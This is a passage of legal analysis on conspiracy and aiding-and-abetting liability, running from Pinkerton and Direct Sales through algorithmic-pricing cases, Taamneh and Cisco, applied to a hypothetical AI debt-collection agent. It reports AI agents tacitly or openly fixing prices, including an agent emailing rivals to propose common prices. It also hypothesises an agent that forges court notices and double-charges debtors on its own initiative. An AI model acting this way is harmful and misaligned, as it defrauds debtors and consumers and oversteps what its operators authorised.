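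The Court upheld Daniel's convictions anyway. It reasoned that conspirators act for one another as partners until the scheme ends or one of them takes a positive step to withdraw, and Daniel had taken none. The rule does not cover a crime that did nothing to further the conspiracy, that fell outside its scope, or that the parties could not reasonably have foreseen as a natural consequence of their agreement.

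*Pinkerton* is harsher in one respect than the foresight rule that English courts abandoned in *Jogee*, because a conspirator can be guilty of a crime he did not foresee if it was reasonably foreseeable.

Justice Rutledge dissented. He pointed out that Congress had separately defined committing an offence, helping with it and conspiring to commit it. The evidence showed only that Daniel had at some point agreed with Walter to do this sort of thing, and the majority had used that to find him guilty of particular acts by Walter. Rutledge seems right that a conviction for conspiracy already punishes what Daniel did. The *Model Penal Code* later left the rule out, but defendants still have to challenge it elsewhere. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (2025) responds to Deon Reese, who had asked the Supreme Court to overrule it.

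The *Pinkerton* rule cannot apply to parties who never agreed on a crime, however predictable the crime was. A conspirator is liable because of the agreement, and the majority in *Pinkerton* found his criminal intent in the act of forming it. Foreseeability only limits which crimes he answers for. Prosecutors who cannot prove a conspiracy have to show that the defendant consciously took part in the crime itself. The Department of Justice's guidance for federal prosecutors, *Pinkerton vs. Aiding and Abetting*, therefore treats *Pinkerton* as the narrower of the two routes to liability.

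### When a supplier becomes a conspirator

Suppliers are a hard case for the agreement requirement, because they deal with the criminal, make money from him and may know quite well what he is doing. In the case that reached the U.S. Supreme Court as *United States v. Falcone* (1940), prosecutors charged 68 people over 22 illegal stills around Utica, New York. Five of the accused were traders who had sold sugar, yeast or cans that ended up with the distillers.

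The evidence against the five was thin. Joseph Falcone had talked to two of the distillers, one of whom was his brother-in-law. Salvatore Falcone had twice visited a restaurant that some of the conspirators used, to collect money for the Red Cross and for a monument to Marconi. A grocer named Alberico had refused one distiller credit because his business was "too risky". A jury convicted all five, an appeals court reversed the convictions, and the Supreme Court upheld the reversal. Nobody can join a conspiracy without knowing that it exists, and even if the traders knew that a customer would make illegal spirits, they did not necessarily know that he was conspiring with anyone.

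The government had conceded that the traders had no agreement with the distillers they supplied, so the Court did not have to decide when a series of sales amounts to an agreement. That issue came up three years later in *Direct Sales Co. v. United States*.

Direct Sales was a mail-order drug wholesaler in Buffalo, New York. One of its customers, Dr John Tate, practised in a South Carolina town of about 2,000 people and sold morphine illegally to addicts and dealers. An average American physician needed no more than 400 quarter-grain tablets a year. Between November 1937 and January 1940, Tate bought 79,000 half-grain tablets, well over 150 times the normal requirement.

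The company had encouraged Tate. It gave 50 per cent discounts on narcotics and listed morphine in lots of up to 5,000 tablets, when many competitors listed no more than 100. In 1936 the Bureau of Narcotics told the company that convicted physicians were using it as a source. The company dropped the largest lots but went on selling Tate 1,000 tablets at a time, and once sent him a letter with a red sticker suggesting that he stock up while the discounts lasted. When the Bureau later asked it to end the discounts, it lowered its list price by the same amount.

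The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the company's conviction for conspiring with Tate. Nobody from Direct Sales had ever met him, but the Court held that a tacit understanding built over years of dealing was enough. It distinguished the company from the sugar traders in *Falcone* for several reasons. Morphine was a restricted drug with a small lawful market, so large orders gave the seller much clearer notice of a crime than large orders for sugar. Advertising and discounts could not enlarge that lawful market by much, and mostly increased illegal sales. The company also had a "stake in the venture", because it earned profits that it knew could come only from Tate's crimes.

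Knowledge alone would not have been enough. The Court accepted that a seller who is merely indifferent to what a buyer does with the goods may not be part of the conspiracy. It allowed fairly wide latitude even to a seller who keeps selling with full knowledge, as long as he does nothing to stimulate the purchases. A supplier joins the conspiracy when its conduct shows that it wants the buyer's crime to succeed, and active promotion is the best evidence of that.

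A general-purpose language model is much closer to sugar than to morphine, because it has many lawful uses and almost anyone may buy access to it. The same is true of a connector that sends messages, so a bulk discount on messages proves very little. But suppose the fine-tuner in the debt case learns that one customer's agent is sending forged court notices, then offers that customer a cheaper rate for sending more and adjusts the model to make the letterheads more convincing. A jury could infer that the fine-tuner had joined the customer's fraud, even if neither had ever mentioned it. If the fine-tuner had learned of the forgeries and only left the subscription running, it would have a respectable defence to conspiracy, though perhaps not to a charge of aiding and abetting.

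### Hubs, spokes and rims

Conspiracies often form around one person who deals separately with everybody else. American lawyers compare this arrangement to a wheel. The central person is the *hub*, each person who deals with him is a *spoke*, and an agreement connecting the spokes is the *rim*. Without that agreement, there may be many small conspiracies between the hub and individual spokes, but no single conspiracy that includes them all.

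In *Kotteakos v. United States*, which the Supreme Court decided on the same day as *Pinkerton*, no single agreement linked the defendants. Simon Brown, a broker, helped people get government-insured renovation loans by lying on their applications. Most of his clients had nothing to do with one another, but prosecutors charged Brown and 31 others with a single conspiracy. The government later admitted that there had been at least eight. The Court reversed the convictions before it because the jury had heard extensive evidence about strangers' frauds and might have held it against the wrong people. If all the clients had joined one agreement, *Pinkerton* could have made each of them guilty of every other client's false application.

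A court can find that parties had an agreement with each other without direct evidence of it. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of two affiliated Texas cinema chains wrote to eight film distributors. He asked them to stop cheaper cinemas, which showed films after their first run, from charging less than 25 cents for an evening showing of a top film or including one in a double bill. Every copy of the letter named all eight as addressees. The distributors largely did what he asked in the cities where his main chain operated, and prosecutors had no direct evidence that they had discussed it with each other.

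The Court still upheld the finding that the distributors had agreed among themselves. A distributor that imposed these terms alone would have risked losing business to the other seven, but all of them stood to gain if they acted together. Each one knew from the letter that its rivals had received the same proposal. None of the companies had the executives responsible for the decision testify that they had made it independently. The Court held that, in these circumstances, it was enough that each distributor knew the plan called for joint action and went along with it.

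The reasoning depends on what each distributor knew about the others. If the manager had written eight private letters, the distributors might have made the same decisions, but there would have been much less reason to infer an agreement.

### Why similar behaviour is not enough

Competitors often behave alike without agreeing to. The owners of two petrol stations on opposite corners can see each other's prices. If one cuts its price by five cents, the other will match it within the hour, so neither gains much by cutting, and both may keep their prices high for years. Economists and lawyers call this *conscious parallelism*. It can cost customers as much as a cartel does, but American antitrust law allows it. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the federal law against cartels, requires a "contract, combination … or conspiracy", and judges have struggled to see how they could order a business to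 ignore its competitors' prices.

*Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) applied this rule at the start of a lawsuit. The large regional telephone companies had stayed out of one another's territories and resisted new competitors in similar ways, and customers sued, alleging that the companies must have agreed to do so. The Supreme Court dismissed the case because each company had its own obvious reasons to act this way. Plaintiffs must now plead facts that plausibly suggest an agreement before they can use *discovery*, the stage when each side must hand over its documents. This is a serious obstacle when the best evidence of an agreement is on the defendants' computers.

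### Shared pricing software

Cases about pricing software involve all of these rules, and they are the closest that courts have come to the problem of parties who coordinate without contact. A hotel or landlord connects the software to its booking or leasing system, which continuously supplies its prices and vacancies. The software forecasts demand and recommends a price, often several times a day. If competitors all use the same product, their prices may move together even though they have never spoken to each other. The vendor is plainly a hub, and its customers are the spokes. Whether there is also a rim, meaning an agreement among the customers, may depend on what the software does with each customer's private data and what the other customers know about it.

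The best-known litigation concerns RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords across the United States. The Department of Justice and eight states sued the company in August 2024. They alleged that competing landlords gave RealPage private information about their leases, including the rents tenants actually paid, and that RealPage used it to recommend rents to all of them. In 2023, a federal judge in Tennessee had already allowed most of the claims in a separate class action by tenants to proceed. He found that the strongest sign of an agreement was that each landlord gave RealPage its data knowing that RealPage required the same from its rivals and would use all of it to recommend rents. The reasoning is much the same as in *Interstate Circuit*, which involved a letter rather than shared data.

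The Department announced a proposed settlement with RealPage in November 2025. Under its terms, the software may not use competitors' private data when it generates a recommendation. RealPage may still train its models on such data if it is at least twelve months old, but the models may not estimate effects for any area smaller than a state. The company must also remove or redesign features that discouraged price cuts or aligned competitors' prices, stop surveying landlords for sensitive information, and accept a court-appointed monitor. It admitted no wrongdoing and paid no fine. In the tenants' case, landlords and other defendants had agreed a month earlier to pay a total of more than $141 million.

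These terms govern the flow of information, regardless of what any landlord intended. That makes them easier to enforce than a ban on colluding, since an engineer can check the age of the data a model uses. It also means they don't stop software from reaching high prices using public data.

Two cases about casino-hotels show how much depends on the data. Both involve Rainmaker, software that the technology company Cendyn bought in 2019. In the Ninth Circuit's *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025), guests on the Las Vegas Strip complained that prices had risen after competing hotels licensed it. The hotels had signed up at different times over about a decade. The guests first alleged that the hotels had agreed among themselves to use the software and follow its recommendations. On appeal, they dropped that claim and argued instead that the separate licences together harmed competition.

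The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected this. Each licence required a hotel to pay for software and Cendyn to provide it, and none restricted what a hotel could charge. The judges compared Cendyn to a market research firm. If several hotels learn from the same consultant that guests will pay to sleep late, they may all start charging for a late check-out, but they still have reason to compete with one another. The guests had not alleged that Cendyn pooled the hotels' confidential data or used one hotel's data to advise another, and the judges noted that their analysis might change if it did. *Gibson* is now final, because the Supreme Court declined to hear it on 20 April 2026. Bloomberg Law's *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels* (2026) reported that companies were facing dozens of similar suits at the time.

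Three months later, the Third Circuit reached the opposite result in the Atlantic City case, *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026), reviving a class action that a New Jersey judge had dismissed for lack of a rim. *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026), an advisory from the law firm Arnold & Porter, identifies it as the first federal appeals decision to let an algorithmic price-fixing claim survive a motion to dismiss. These guests did allege an agreement among the hotels. They also alleged that Rainmaker processed each hotel's private data "along with" the same kind of data from its competitors, and that every hotel knew this and knew that the others did too.

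Parallel conduct was not enough by itself, so the guests needed what American courts call *plus factors*, additional facts that point to an agreement. The Third Circuit lists three main kinds: a motive to conspire, conduct that would be against a company's interests if it were competing, and signs of a traditional conspiracy, such as exchanges of information. It recognised that the first two may mean little in a market with only a few sellers, where even companies acting alone are reluctant to start a price war.

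It found more than that here. Casino-hotels normally sell rooms cheaply because guests gamble, so a hotel with empty rooms ought to cut its rates. According to the guests, the hotels' combined occupancy fell by 8 per cent between 2017 and 2019 while their room revenue rose by about 22 per cent. The hotels allegedly accepted the software's price 90 per cent of the time. Only staff with special permission could override it, and Cendyn scored each hotel on how often they did. A former Cendyn executive had also publicly urged hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom".

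The New Jersey judge thought the claim failed because the hotels had adopted the software over fourteen years. The Third Circuit disagreed, because the alleged conspiracy was in how the hotels used the software from 2018 onwards, regardless of why they had bought it. It also did not require the guests to explain how the algorithm combined the data, since they could not find that out without discovery. The judges borrowed a test from Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting chair of the Federal Trade Commission. Under that test, if a man named Bob may not collect confidential price strategies from every company in a market and then tell them all what to charge, an algorithm probably may not either.

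Arnold & Porter describes the ruling as a break from the Ninth Circuit, and Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, sees it as lowering the bar for such claims. The two appeals are easier to reconcile than this suggests, because the Las Vegas guests had given up the claim that the hotels agreed with each other and did not allege pooling, while the Atlantic City guests alleged both. The courts still disagree about how to read the prices. The Third Circuit could think of no explanation except collusion for hotels that kept rates up while rooms stood empty. The Ninth Circuit had suggested that a hotel may simply have discovered that fewer guests at higher rates are more profitable. One of the Atlantic City hotels, the Hard Rock, did not fit the alleged pattern, since its prices showed no clear trend and its occupancy mostly rose.

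The Third Circuit did not decide whether the Atlantic City hotels conspired. It had to assume that the guests' allegations were true, and it sent the case back to New Jersey, where the guests will have to prove them.

California has made such claims easier to bring. AB 325, in force since 1 January 2026, covers any "common pricing algorithm", meaning a method that two or more persons use and that draws on competitors' data, private or not, to recommend or influence a price. The statute prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, which was probably unlawful already. It also prohibits anyone who uses or distributes one from coercing others into adopting its recommended price, and this ban applies even if competitors have made no agreement. Plaintiffs under California's antitrust law also no longer have to plead facts that tend to rule out independent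 action. A plaintiff in a California court may therefore reach discovery with a complaint that a federal judge would dismiss under *Twombly*.

European Union law also prohibits *concerted practices*, in which companies knowingly replace competition with practical cooperation, even without an agreement. In *Eturas* (2016), the administrator of a Lithuanian travel-booking system sent the travel agencies that used it a message announcing a cap on discounts, then built the cap into the software. The Court of Justice held that sending the message did not prove that any agency had read it. But an agency that knew of the message could be presumed to have taken part unless it publicly distanced itself, reported the matter to the authorities or produced other evidence to the contrary, such as regularly giving bigger discounts. An American court would probably treat silence after such a message as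 weaker evidence, although the distributors' silence at trial counted against them in *Interstate Circuit*.

### High prices without any agreement

All of these cases involved a vendor in the middle. In 2024 Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer published an experiment without one. They had pairs of pricing agents, each running on the language model GPT-4, compete in a simulated market for 300 rounds. In each round an agent saw recent prices and its own sales and profits, read notes it had written for itself earlier, and chose a new price. The researchers told the agents to maximise long-run profit but never mentioned collusion, and the agents could not message each other.

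In the standard market model the researchers used, a unit costs 1 to make. If each seller sets its best price given the other's, both charge about 1.47. A single owner of both businesses would charge about 1.92, and each business would earn about 50% more. But when both sellers charge 1.92, either one can raise its profit for that round by about a fifth by cutting its price to about 1.66. High prices therefore last only if each seller expects the other to retaliate against a price cut.

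The agents' prices settled above the competitive level, by an amount that depended on wording no lawyer would have noticed. Agents told not to do anything that undermined profitability set prices closer to the monopoly level, and their notes mentioned the danger of a price war more often. Agents told that undercutting a competitor usually sells more set lower prices, though still above the competitive level. The experiment shows that two businesses could each give a lawful instruction and end up with something close to cartel prices. It cannot show how common such pricing is, because real markets have more sellers and less predictable demand, and GPT-4 is now an old model.

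These facts do not amount to a conspiracy under American law. Neither owner has communicated with the other, and two sellers who avoid a price war because each expects retaliation are doing what the petrol stations did. The notes do not change this, because each agent wrote its notes only for itself.

More recent agents have gone further. In February 2026 Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, reported on a simulation in which several agents operated competing vending machines and could email one another. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had instructions to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. Nobody had told it to fix prices, but it proposed common prices to its competitors, and they raised theirs. Such emails between human managers would be direct evidence of a criminal conspiracy.

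### The debt case, and messages between agents

The parties in the debt case do have agreements. The fine-tuner has a licence from the developer, the user subscribes to the fine-tuner's service, and the tool provider has a contract for carrying messages and payments. A prosecutor could easily prove all of these. But their object is to collect overdue invoices, which is lawful in both the United States and England, and an agreement to do something lawful does not become a conspiracy because one side's software produces forged notices in carrying it out. *Pinkerton* does not help the prosecutor either, because there was no criminal agreement, even if forged notices were a foreseeable result of training a model to be persistent.

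The fine-tuner probably has other customers. Suppose that fifty firms use its model, and that the agents of ten of them start forging notices in the same month. The arrangement resembles a wheel without a rim, because the firms have no agreement with each other, even if each firm knows that its competitors use the same model. Each film distributor needed the others to go along with the plan, whereas a forged notice brings in money for a firm whether or not a rival sends one too.

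Suppose instead that the fine-tuner offers, on a call, to make the letters look as if they came from a court, and the user accepts. That is a conspiracy to defraud. If the user then decides to charge debtors' cards twice, the fine-tuner may be guilty of that too under *Pinkerton*, provided that the double charging furthered the scheme and was reasonably foreseeable. The result could be different if the agent made the double charges on its own initiative, because *Pinkerton* makes a conspirator liable for offences that another conspirator commits, and an AI agent cannot be a conspirator. Unless one of the humans intended the double charges or knew of them, there may be no theft for which the other could be liable.

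The same point explains why messages between agents do not make their owners conspirators. Suppose two rival debt collectors each run an AI agent, and the agents settle by email on a uniform "late fee" of $50. The emails record a plan, as the messages of the agents that broke into Hugging Face may have, but they do not record what any person had in mind. When a sales manager fixes prices, an American court can attribute the manager's intent to the company, but an AI agent has no intent in law that a court could attribute to anyone. If neither owner told its agent to deal with competitors, and neither knows that it did, the owners have not agreed on anything.

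In a civil antitrust case, a plaintiff could still make a respectable argument that the two owners are parties to a price-fixing contract they have never read. The Sherman Act prohibits every "contract" in unreasonable restraint of trade as well as every conspiracy, and nearly every American state has enacted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which two electronic agents can form a contract even if no human is aware of it. But the Third Circuit explains that courts read "contract" in Section 1 together with "combination" and "conspiracy", and look for something like a "conscious commitment to a common scheme". An owner who knows nothing of the agreement cannot have made that commitment. To hold these owners liable, a court would have to loosen the test and then explain why a company should be liable for a bargain its software made without its knowledge, but not for parallel pricing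 without communication, as in the GPT-4 experiment.

The owners may later learn of the emails. If one of them reads them, sees that the $50 fee depends on the rival charging it too, and leaves the agent running, its position starts to resemble that of a film distributor holding the manager's letter. A jury would still need evidence that the other owner knew, because a conspiracy needs at least two parties. But if both companies' weekly reports quoted the emails and both companies kept the fee, a plaintiff would have a good case that the two owners had adopted the bargain.

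## Aiding and abetting in civil law

A victim who cannot prove an agreement may still be able to sue someone who helped the wrongdoer. In most American states, a person is liable for another's *tort*, or civil wrong, if he knows that the other's conduct is wrongful and gives it substantial assistance or encouragement. Such a claim is most useful when the main wrongdoer is bankrupt, abroad or dead and the helper has money. American federal law has no such general rule. Since *Central Bank of Denver* (1994), a victim suing under a federal statute can hold helpers liable only if Congress provided for it.

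### The burglar's bookkeeper

The leading American case is *Halberstam v. Welch*, which the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. decided in 1983. Bernard Welch stole and sold antiques and jewellery. Linda Hamilton lived with him for five years. Whittemore's *Halberstam v. Welch* recounts that she kept track of the stock in their basement, did his secretarial work and accepted buyers' cheques made out to her. By 1978 they had a combined income of over $1 million a year, although Welch had no job. In December 1980 he killed Michael Halberstam while burgling his house. Hamilton was not there and did not know that Welch planned to go.

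Halberstam's widow sued Hamilton and won, and the appeals court upheld the judgment. Judge Wald set out three elements of aiding and abetting. The person the defendant helps must commit a wrongful act that causes an injury. When helping, the defendant must be generally aware of having a role in something illegal or tortious. The defendant must also knowingly and substantially assist that wrongful act. Courts use six factors to decide whether the assistance was substantial.

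| Factor | Hamilton's case |
|---|---|
| Nature of the act assisted | A long-running trade in stolen goods, which needed someone to handle the sales |
| Amount of help | She acted as banker, bookkeeper and secretary |
| Presence at the time | She was absent, which counted in her favour |
| Relation to the wrongdoer | She was his partner and shared his wealth |
| State of mind | She knew the goods were illegally acquired, and the court inferred that she wanted the business to succeed |
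| Duration of the help | Five years |

Hamilton was liable for the killing even though she knew nothing about it. She only needed to know that Welch was committing some kind of property crime at night, because violence is a foreseeable risk of any such crime. A helper can therefore be liable for further foreseeable harm, much as a conspirator can under *Pinkerton*, but the plaintiff must first prove that the helper knew about an underlying wrong.

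### Why the platforms were not liable for a terrorist attack

In 2016 Congress gave American victims of international terrorism a claim for triple damages against anyone who "aids and abets, by knowingly providing substantial assistance". It named *Halberstam* as the framework for courts to use. The U.S. Supreme Court applied that framework to social media in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023).

A gunman trained by ISIS killed 39 people at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul on New Year's Day 2017. Relatives of one victim sued Twitter, Google and Facebook. They alleged that the companies had known for years, from press coverage, complaints and congressional hearings, that ISIS used their services to recruit members, raise money and spread propaganda. They also alleged that the companies had removed too little of this material and that their algorithms had recommended it to other users. The Ninth Circuit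 allowed the suit to proceed, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed.

The Court accepted that, on these allegations, the companies knew they were playing some role in ISIS's activities, but the claim failed because they had not knowingly given substantial assistance to the attack. According to Willamette Law Online's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the Court read "aids and abets" as requiring "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing".

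ISIS used the platforms on the same terms as more than a billion other people. The Court called the companies' relationship with it "arm's length, passive, and largely indifferent". The algorithms matched ISIS content with users who seemed likely to want it, as they did with all other content. The relatives did not allege that the gunman had used the platforms to plan the attack, or that the companies had encouraged or advised ISIS. Google had allegedly shared advertising revenue with ISIS, but the complaint gave no amounts, so the Court could not tell whether the total was more than $50.

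The relatives' remaining complaint was that the defendants had failed to remove accounts. American courts rarely treat a failure to act as assistance unless the defendant had a separate duty to act. The Court worried that otherwise any phone company could be liable for drug deals its customers arranged by phone.

The Court also treated knowledge and assistance as parts of a single inquiry, in which a weaker showing of one demands a stronger showing of the other. Someone who gives a bomber $100 after reading his plans has not helped much but knows exactly what the money is for. An accountant who runs a gang's finances for ten years has helped so much that a court may need less proof of what he knew about any particular robbery. The relatives could show little of either, since the companies' knowledge was general and their help was remote from the attack.

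A supplier of ordinary services can still be liable. If its help to a group is "pervasive, systemic, and culpable", a court may hold it responsible for everything the group does, as Hamilton was held responsible in *Halberstam v. Welch* for a killing she knew nothing about. In *Twitter v. Taamneh*, the Supreme Court also left room for claims against a supplier that provides a routine service in an unusual way, or sells a terrorist group something so dangerous that an attack is foreseeable.

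Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism* criticises the Court for having "shaken off" the directions that Congress tried to give. The criticism has some merit, because Congress wrote "knowingly" and chose a case in which a bookkeeper, Hamilton, was liable for a murder, while the Court borrowed heavily from criminal cases about intent. But Hamilton worked for one criminal and lived on the proceeds, so the platforms would probably not have been liable even if the Court had applied her case faithfully.

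*Taamneh* left the mental element unclear. Mentzer's *Reading Minds* finds support in the opinion for three tests: knowledge of the wrong, an intention to facilitate it, and a true purpose that it succeed. The precedents also conflict. In *Backun v. United States* (1940), a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of a man who sold stolen goods knowing that the buyer would take them to another state, though he did not particularly want that to happen. The court rejected another appeals court's view, in *Falcone*, that a seller must have a stake in the buyer's crime. It added that the evidence would have supported the conviction even if knowledge alone were not enough.

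The hearing in *Taamneh* exposed the same uncertainty. Justice Kagan asked the government's lawyer whether a bank would be liable if it knew that Osama bin Laden was using his account for terrorism, and he said it would. Justice Alito then asked about a telephone company that learns that a gangster is using his phone for mob business. The lawyer answered, "Perhaps not. Probably not." Mentzer would resolve such cases by putting the mental state on the sliding scale, so that a helper who merely knew about the wrongdoing would be liable only for a great deal of help. This is sensible, but it would not tell a supplier in advance how much help would make it liable.

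### Gun makers and rogue dealers

Two years later the Court considered suppliers who knew that some of their goods reached criminals. Mexico had sued seven American gun makers, alleging that they supplied dealers who illegally sold guns to cartel traffickers. A federal statute protects gun makers from most suits over the criminal misuse of guns, but not if the maker knowingly broke a law on selling or marketing them. Mexico argued that the makers had knowingly broken such laws by aiding and abetting the dealers' illegal sales.

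Justice Kagan (2025), in *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*, rejected Mexico's claim against gun makers for a unanimous Court. Because Mexico relied on the federal criminal aiding-and-abetting statute, she applied the criminal test, under which a helper must take part in a crime "as in something that he wishes to bring about". She had little doubt that illegal sales happened and that the makers knew it. But Mexico did not identify any particular sale that they had assisted, so it needed to show the pervasive and systemic help described in *Taamneh*.

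Mexico's main allegation was that the makers knew which dealers were breaking the law and supplied them anyway. Kagan thought it "far from clear" that this could ever be enough by itself, because the makers treated those dealers just like everyone else, whereas the wholesaler in *Direct Sales* had pushed a known offender to buy more. The allegation was also implausible, because the makers sold to the dealers through distributors, and Mexico neither named the rogue dealers nor explained how the makers would know who they were.

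Two further allegations added little. The makers did not restrict bulk sales or supervise dealers, but this was only a failure to act. Some of them made pistols with Spanish names that the cartels liked, but law-abiding customers might like those pistols too.

The decision does not require state courts to apply a criminal test to ordinary civil claims. Plaintiffs will still find the decision hard to avoid because Kagan relied throughout on *Taamneh*, a civil case.

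### What *Cisco* decided

Cisco was accused of much more active help in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026). Practitioners of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China banned in 1999, alleged that Cisco had designed a surveillance system to identify them for the Chinese authorities. According to their complaint, Cisco's marketing in China promoted its technology as useful for the campaign against Falun Gong, and its engineers in California maintained and expanded the system. Officials allegedly used information from the system while torturing people to make them renounce their beliefs. The practitioners sued in 2011, but the case never went to trial.

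On 23 June 2026 the Court ruled that two federal statutes give no claim for aiding and abetting. The Alien Tort Statute of 1789 lets federal courts hear foreigners' suits over violations of international law, but does not itself create a right to sue. The Court held, by six votes to three, that judges may not create new rights to sue under it, including against people who aid and abet violations. The Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991 creates a right to sue a person who "subjects" someone to torture. The Court held that this word does not cover people who help the torturer, and only Justice Sotomayor disagreed with that result.

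The Supreme Court reversed the Ninth Circuit's 2023 judgment without deciding what state of mind a technology supplier must have to be liable as a helper. The Ninth Circuit had held that knowledge was enough under international law. The Supreme Court also did not find that Cisco's alleged help was too passive or too remote. If it had applied *Taamneh*, the practitioners would have had a much better case than the relatives of the Istanbul victim, because the practitioners alleged that Cisco built its product for the wrongdoer's purpose. State tort law, which would govern most claims in the debt case, was not at issue.

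Justice Barrett defended the ruling mainly by arguing that Congress, not judges, should decide who can sue. She thought this especially important when a verdict against an American company would require a court to find that a foreign government had committed atrocities. Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which filed a brief supporting Cisco, emphasises that Commerce Department regulations permitted the sales. Livshiz, Harkness and colleagues (2026) point out in *Supreme Court All But Ends Corporate Liability for Aiding-and-Abetting Human Rights Abuses* that such suits can last for years and cost companies a great deal even when they have no merit.

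Justice Sotomayor accused the majority of overruling *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004) without admitting it. That decision had allowed judges to recognise a few new claims. The majority still allowed suits over piracy, offences against ambassadors and violations of safe conduct, none of which the 1789 statute mentions, and she saw no good reason to treat torture differently. She also doubted that the ruling was needed to protect relations with China, since Congress and the executive had both publicly condemned China's treatment of Falun Gong. She cited a study that counted 300 suits under the statute by 2022, 52 of them successful, as evidence that the courts were not overwhelmed. Partners in Justice International (2026), a human-rights group, also objects that the ruling reaches far beyond Cisco.

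The majority's argument is stronger on the torture statute. Justices Kagan and Jackson, who dissented on the Alien Tort Statute, agreed that "subjects" does not cover helpers, although they rejected the majority's suggestion that Congress must use the words "aiding and abetting". The critics have the stronger argument on the Alien Tort Statute, because an offence against an ambassador can affect foreign relations as much as torture can. A sale can comply with the export rules and still be knowing assistance.

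### English law requires a shared aim

English civil law is harder on claimants, because knowingly helping someone commit a tort does not by itself make the helper liable. The claimant must usually prove either that the defendant *procured* the tort, by inducing the other person to commit it, or that the two acted in a *common design*.

The UK Supreme Court set out the rule on common design in *Sea Shepherd UK v Fish & Fish* (2015). In 2010, activists on a Sea Shepherd ship attacked a fish farm company's cages in the Mediterranean and released its bluefin tuna. The company sued several parties, including the campaign's British charity, which had raised £1,730 for the operation through a mailed appeal. The judges agreed on three requirements for liability: the defendant must assist an act, the assistance must be part of a common design that the act take place, and the act must be a tort. By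 three votes to two, they held that the charity was not liable because its help had been trivial. Any help that was more than trivial would have been enough, however little it contributed to the result.

*Lifestyle Equities v Ahmed* clarified what a helper must know to be liable. Kashif and Bushra Ahmed ran a company that sold clothes with a "santa monica polo club" logo, which was similar enough to Lifestyle's "beverly hills polo club" marks to infringe them. Trade mark liability is strict, so the company was liable whatever it knew. The lower courts had held the Ahmeds liable too, without finding that they knew or should have known that customers might confuse the logos.

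The UK Supreme Court's *Press Summary of Lifestyle Equities CV and another v Ahmed and another* (2024) explains that a person who causes someone else to commit a wrong is liable as an accessory only if he knows the essential facts that make the act wrongful. This applies to both procurement and common design, even where the main wrongdoer's liability is strict. Being company directors gave the Ahmeds no special protection, but their appeal succeeded because they lacked this knowledge.

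The judgment leaves some doubt about which facts an accessory must know to be liable. Hogarth Chambers' *Supreme Court says accessory liability for strict liability torts requires knowledge* (2024) reads it as requiring an accessory to know at least that the mark is registered and that customers are likely to confuse the two signs. That would protect many honest suppliers, but not one that deliberately avoids finding out, because knowledge includes turning a blind eye. Appleyard Lees' *Directors and IP* therefore advises brand owners who discover an infringement to notify potential defendants immediately.

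### The debt case before anyone complains

In the United States, the suppliers in the debt case are unlikely to be liable for aiding and abetting until somebody learns about the forged notices. Their first defence is that there may be no fraud to assist. A fraud claim generally requires a person who knows that a statement is false or is reckless about its truth, and the user thought its agent was sending ordinary reminders. The user may have been negligent, but a supplier that did not know about the user's carelessness did not knowingly assist it.

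The developer may know that its model sometimes fabricates documents, much as the gun makers knew that some dealers break the law, and it supplies everyone on similar terms. A court could view the developer differently if it did special work for a company it knew was doing wrong, and in 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed an aiding-and-abetting claim against Google over the chatbot company Character.AI to proceed.

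The fine-tuner gave substantial help by training the agent not to give up. If it also saw fake legal threats in its tests, the sliding scale seems to favour the victims. But the fine-tuner knew only that its software might misbehave. When it released the model, the user had done nothing wrong and had no plan to, so the fine-tuner could not have been aware of wrongdoing by another person.

The tool provider has the simplest defence, since it carried messages and payments without knowing that anything was wrong. In England, all three suppliers can also argue that the only aim they shared with the user was to collect real debts. If the law firm has registered its name as a UK trade mark, the user may have unknowingly infringed the mark, but *Lifestyle Equities* protects suppliers that were equally ignorant.

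### Fifty complaints

Now suppose 50 recipients complain to the tool provider. Each names the user and attaches a copy of the forged notice. The provider does nothing, and the agent keeps sending notices and collecting payments.

If the user still doesn't know about the forgery, there is no fraud for the provider to assist, even though the provider now knows more than the user. The victims would need a different claim, such as negligence.

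If the user has read the log and let the agent continue, the user is now committing fraud, and the provider's liability for aiding it depends partly on what the provider knew. Fifty similar complaints with copies attached are strong evidence of knowledge if a responsible employee read them. If nobody read them, the provider was careless, but the victims would have to show that it deliberately avoided the truth to prove knowledge.

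The provider would rely on *Taamneh* and argue that it merely failed to close an account that it offered on the same terms as every other. The victims could point to facts that the plaintiffs in the two Supreme Court cases lacked. The provider deals directly with the user, while the gun makers were two levels away. It knows which customer is committing the fraud and how. Its service also delivers the false notices and collects the money, so its help is much closer to the harm than a social media account was to the shooting.

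The victims' strongest claim would be based on the payments. When the provider delivers messages, it is like the telephone company in Justice Alito's question, but when it collects the proceeds, it is closer to Justice Kagan's bank. In *Casey v. U.S. Bank* (2005), a California appeals court said that ordinary banking transactions can be substantial assistance if the bank actually knows they are helping a customer commit a specific tort. A California court could apply the same reasoning to the provider. If 100 of the 300 victims had already paid when the provider learned of the fraud, the claim would cover at most the $40,000 that the other 200 paid afterwards.

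A court that required the provider to want the fraud to succeed would probably dismiss the claim. *Smith & Wesson* supports that result, and record companies faced a similar difficulty in the copyright case *Cox v. Sony*, even though they had notified an internet provider about infringing customers. The victims would have a much stronger case if, after reading the complaints, the provider did more than continue the service, such as raising the user's sending limit or helping the user's messages get past spam filters.

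In England, the complaints could give the provider the knowledge that *Lifestyle Equities* requires, but they would not prove a common design. A provider that leaves the account open because it does not care what the user does has not joined in the user's aim. English criminal law is stricter, since a manager who deliberately kept the account open could be guilty of helping with the fraud even if the victims could not sue the provider as an accessory.

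## Contributory infringement

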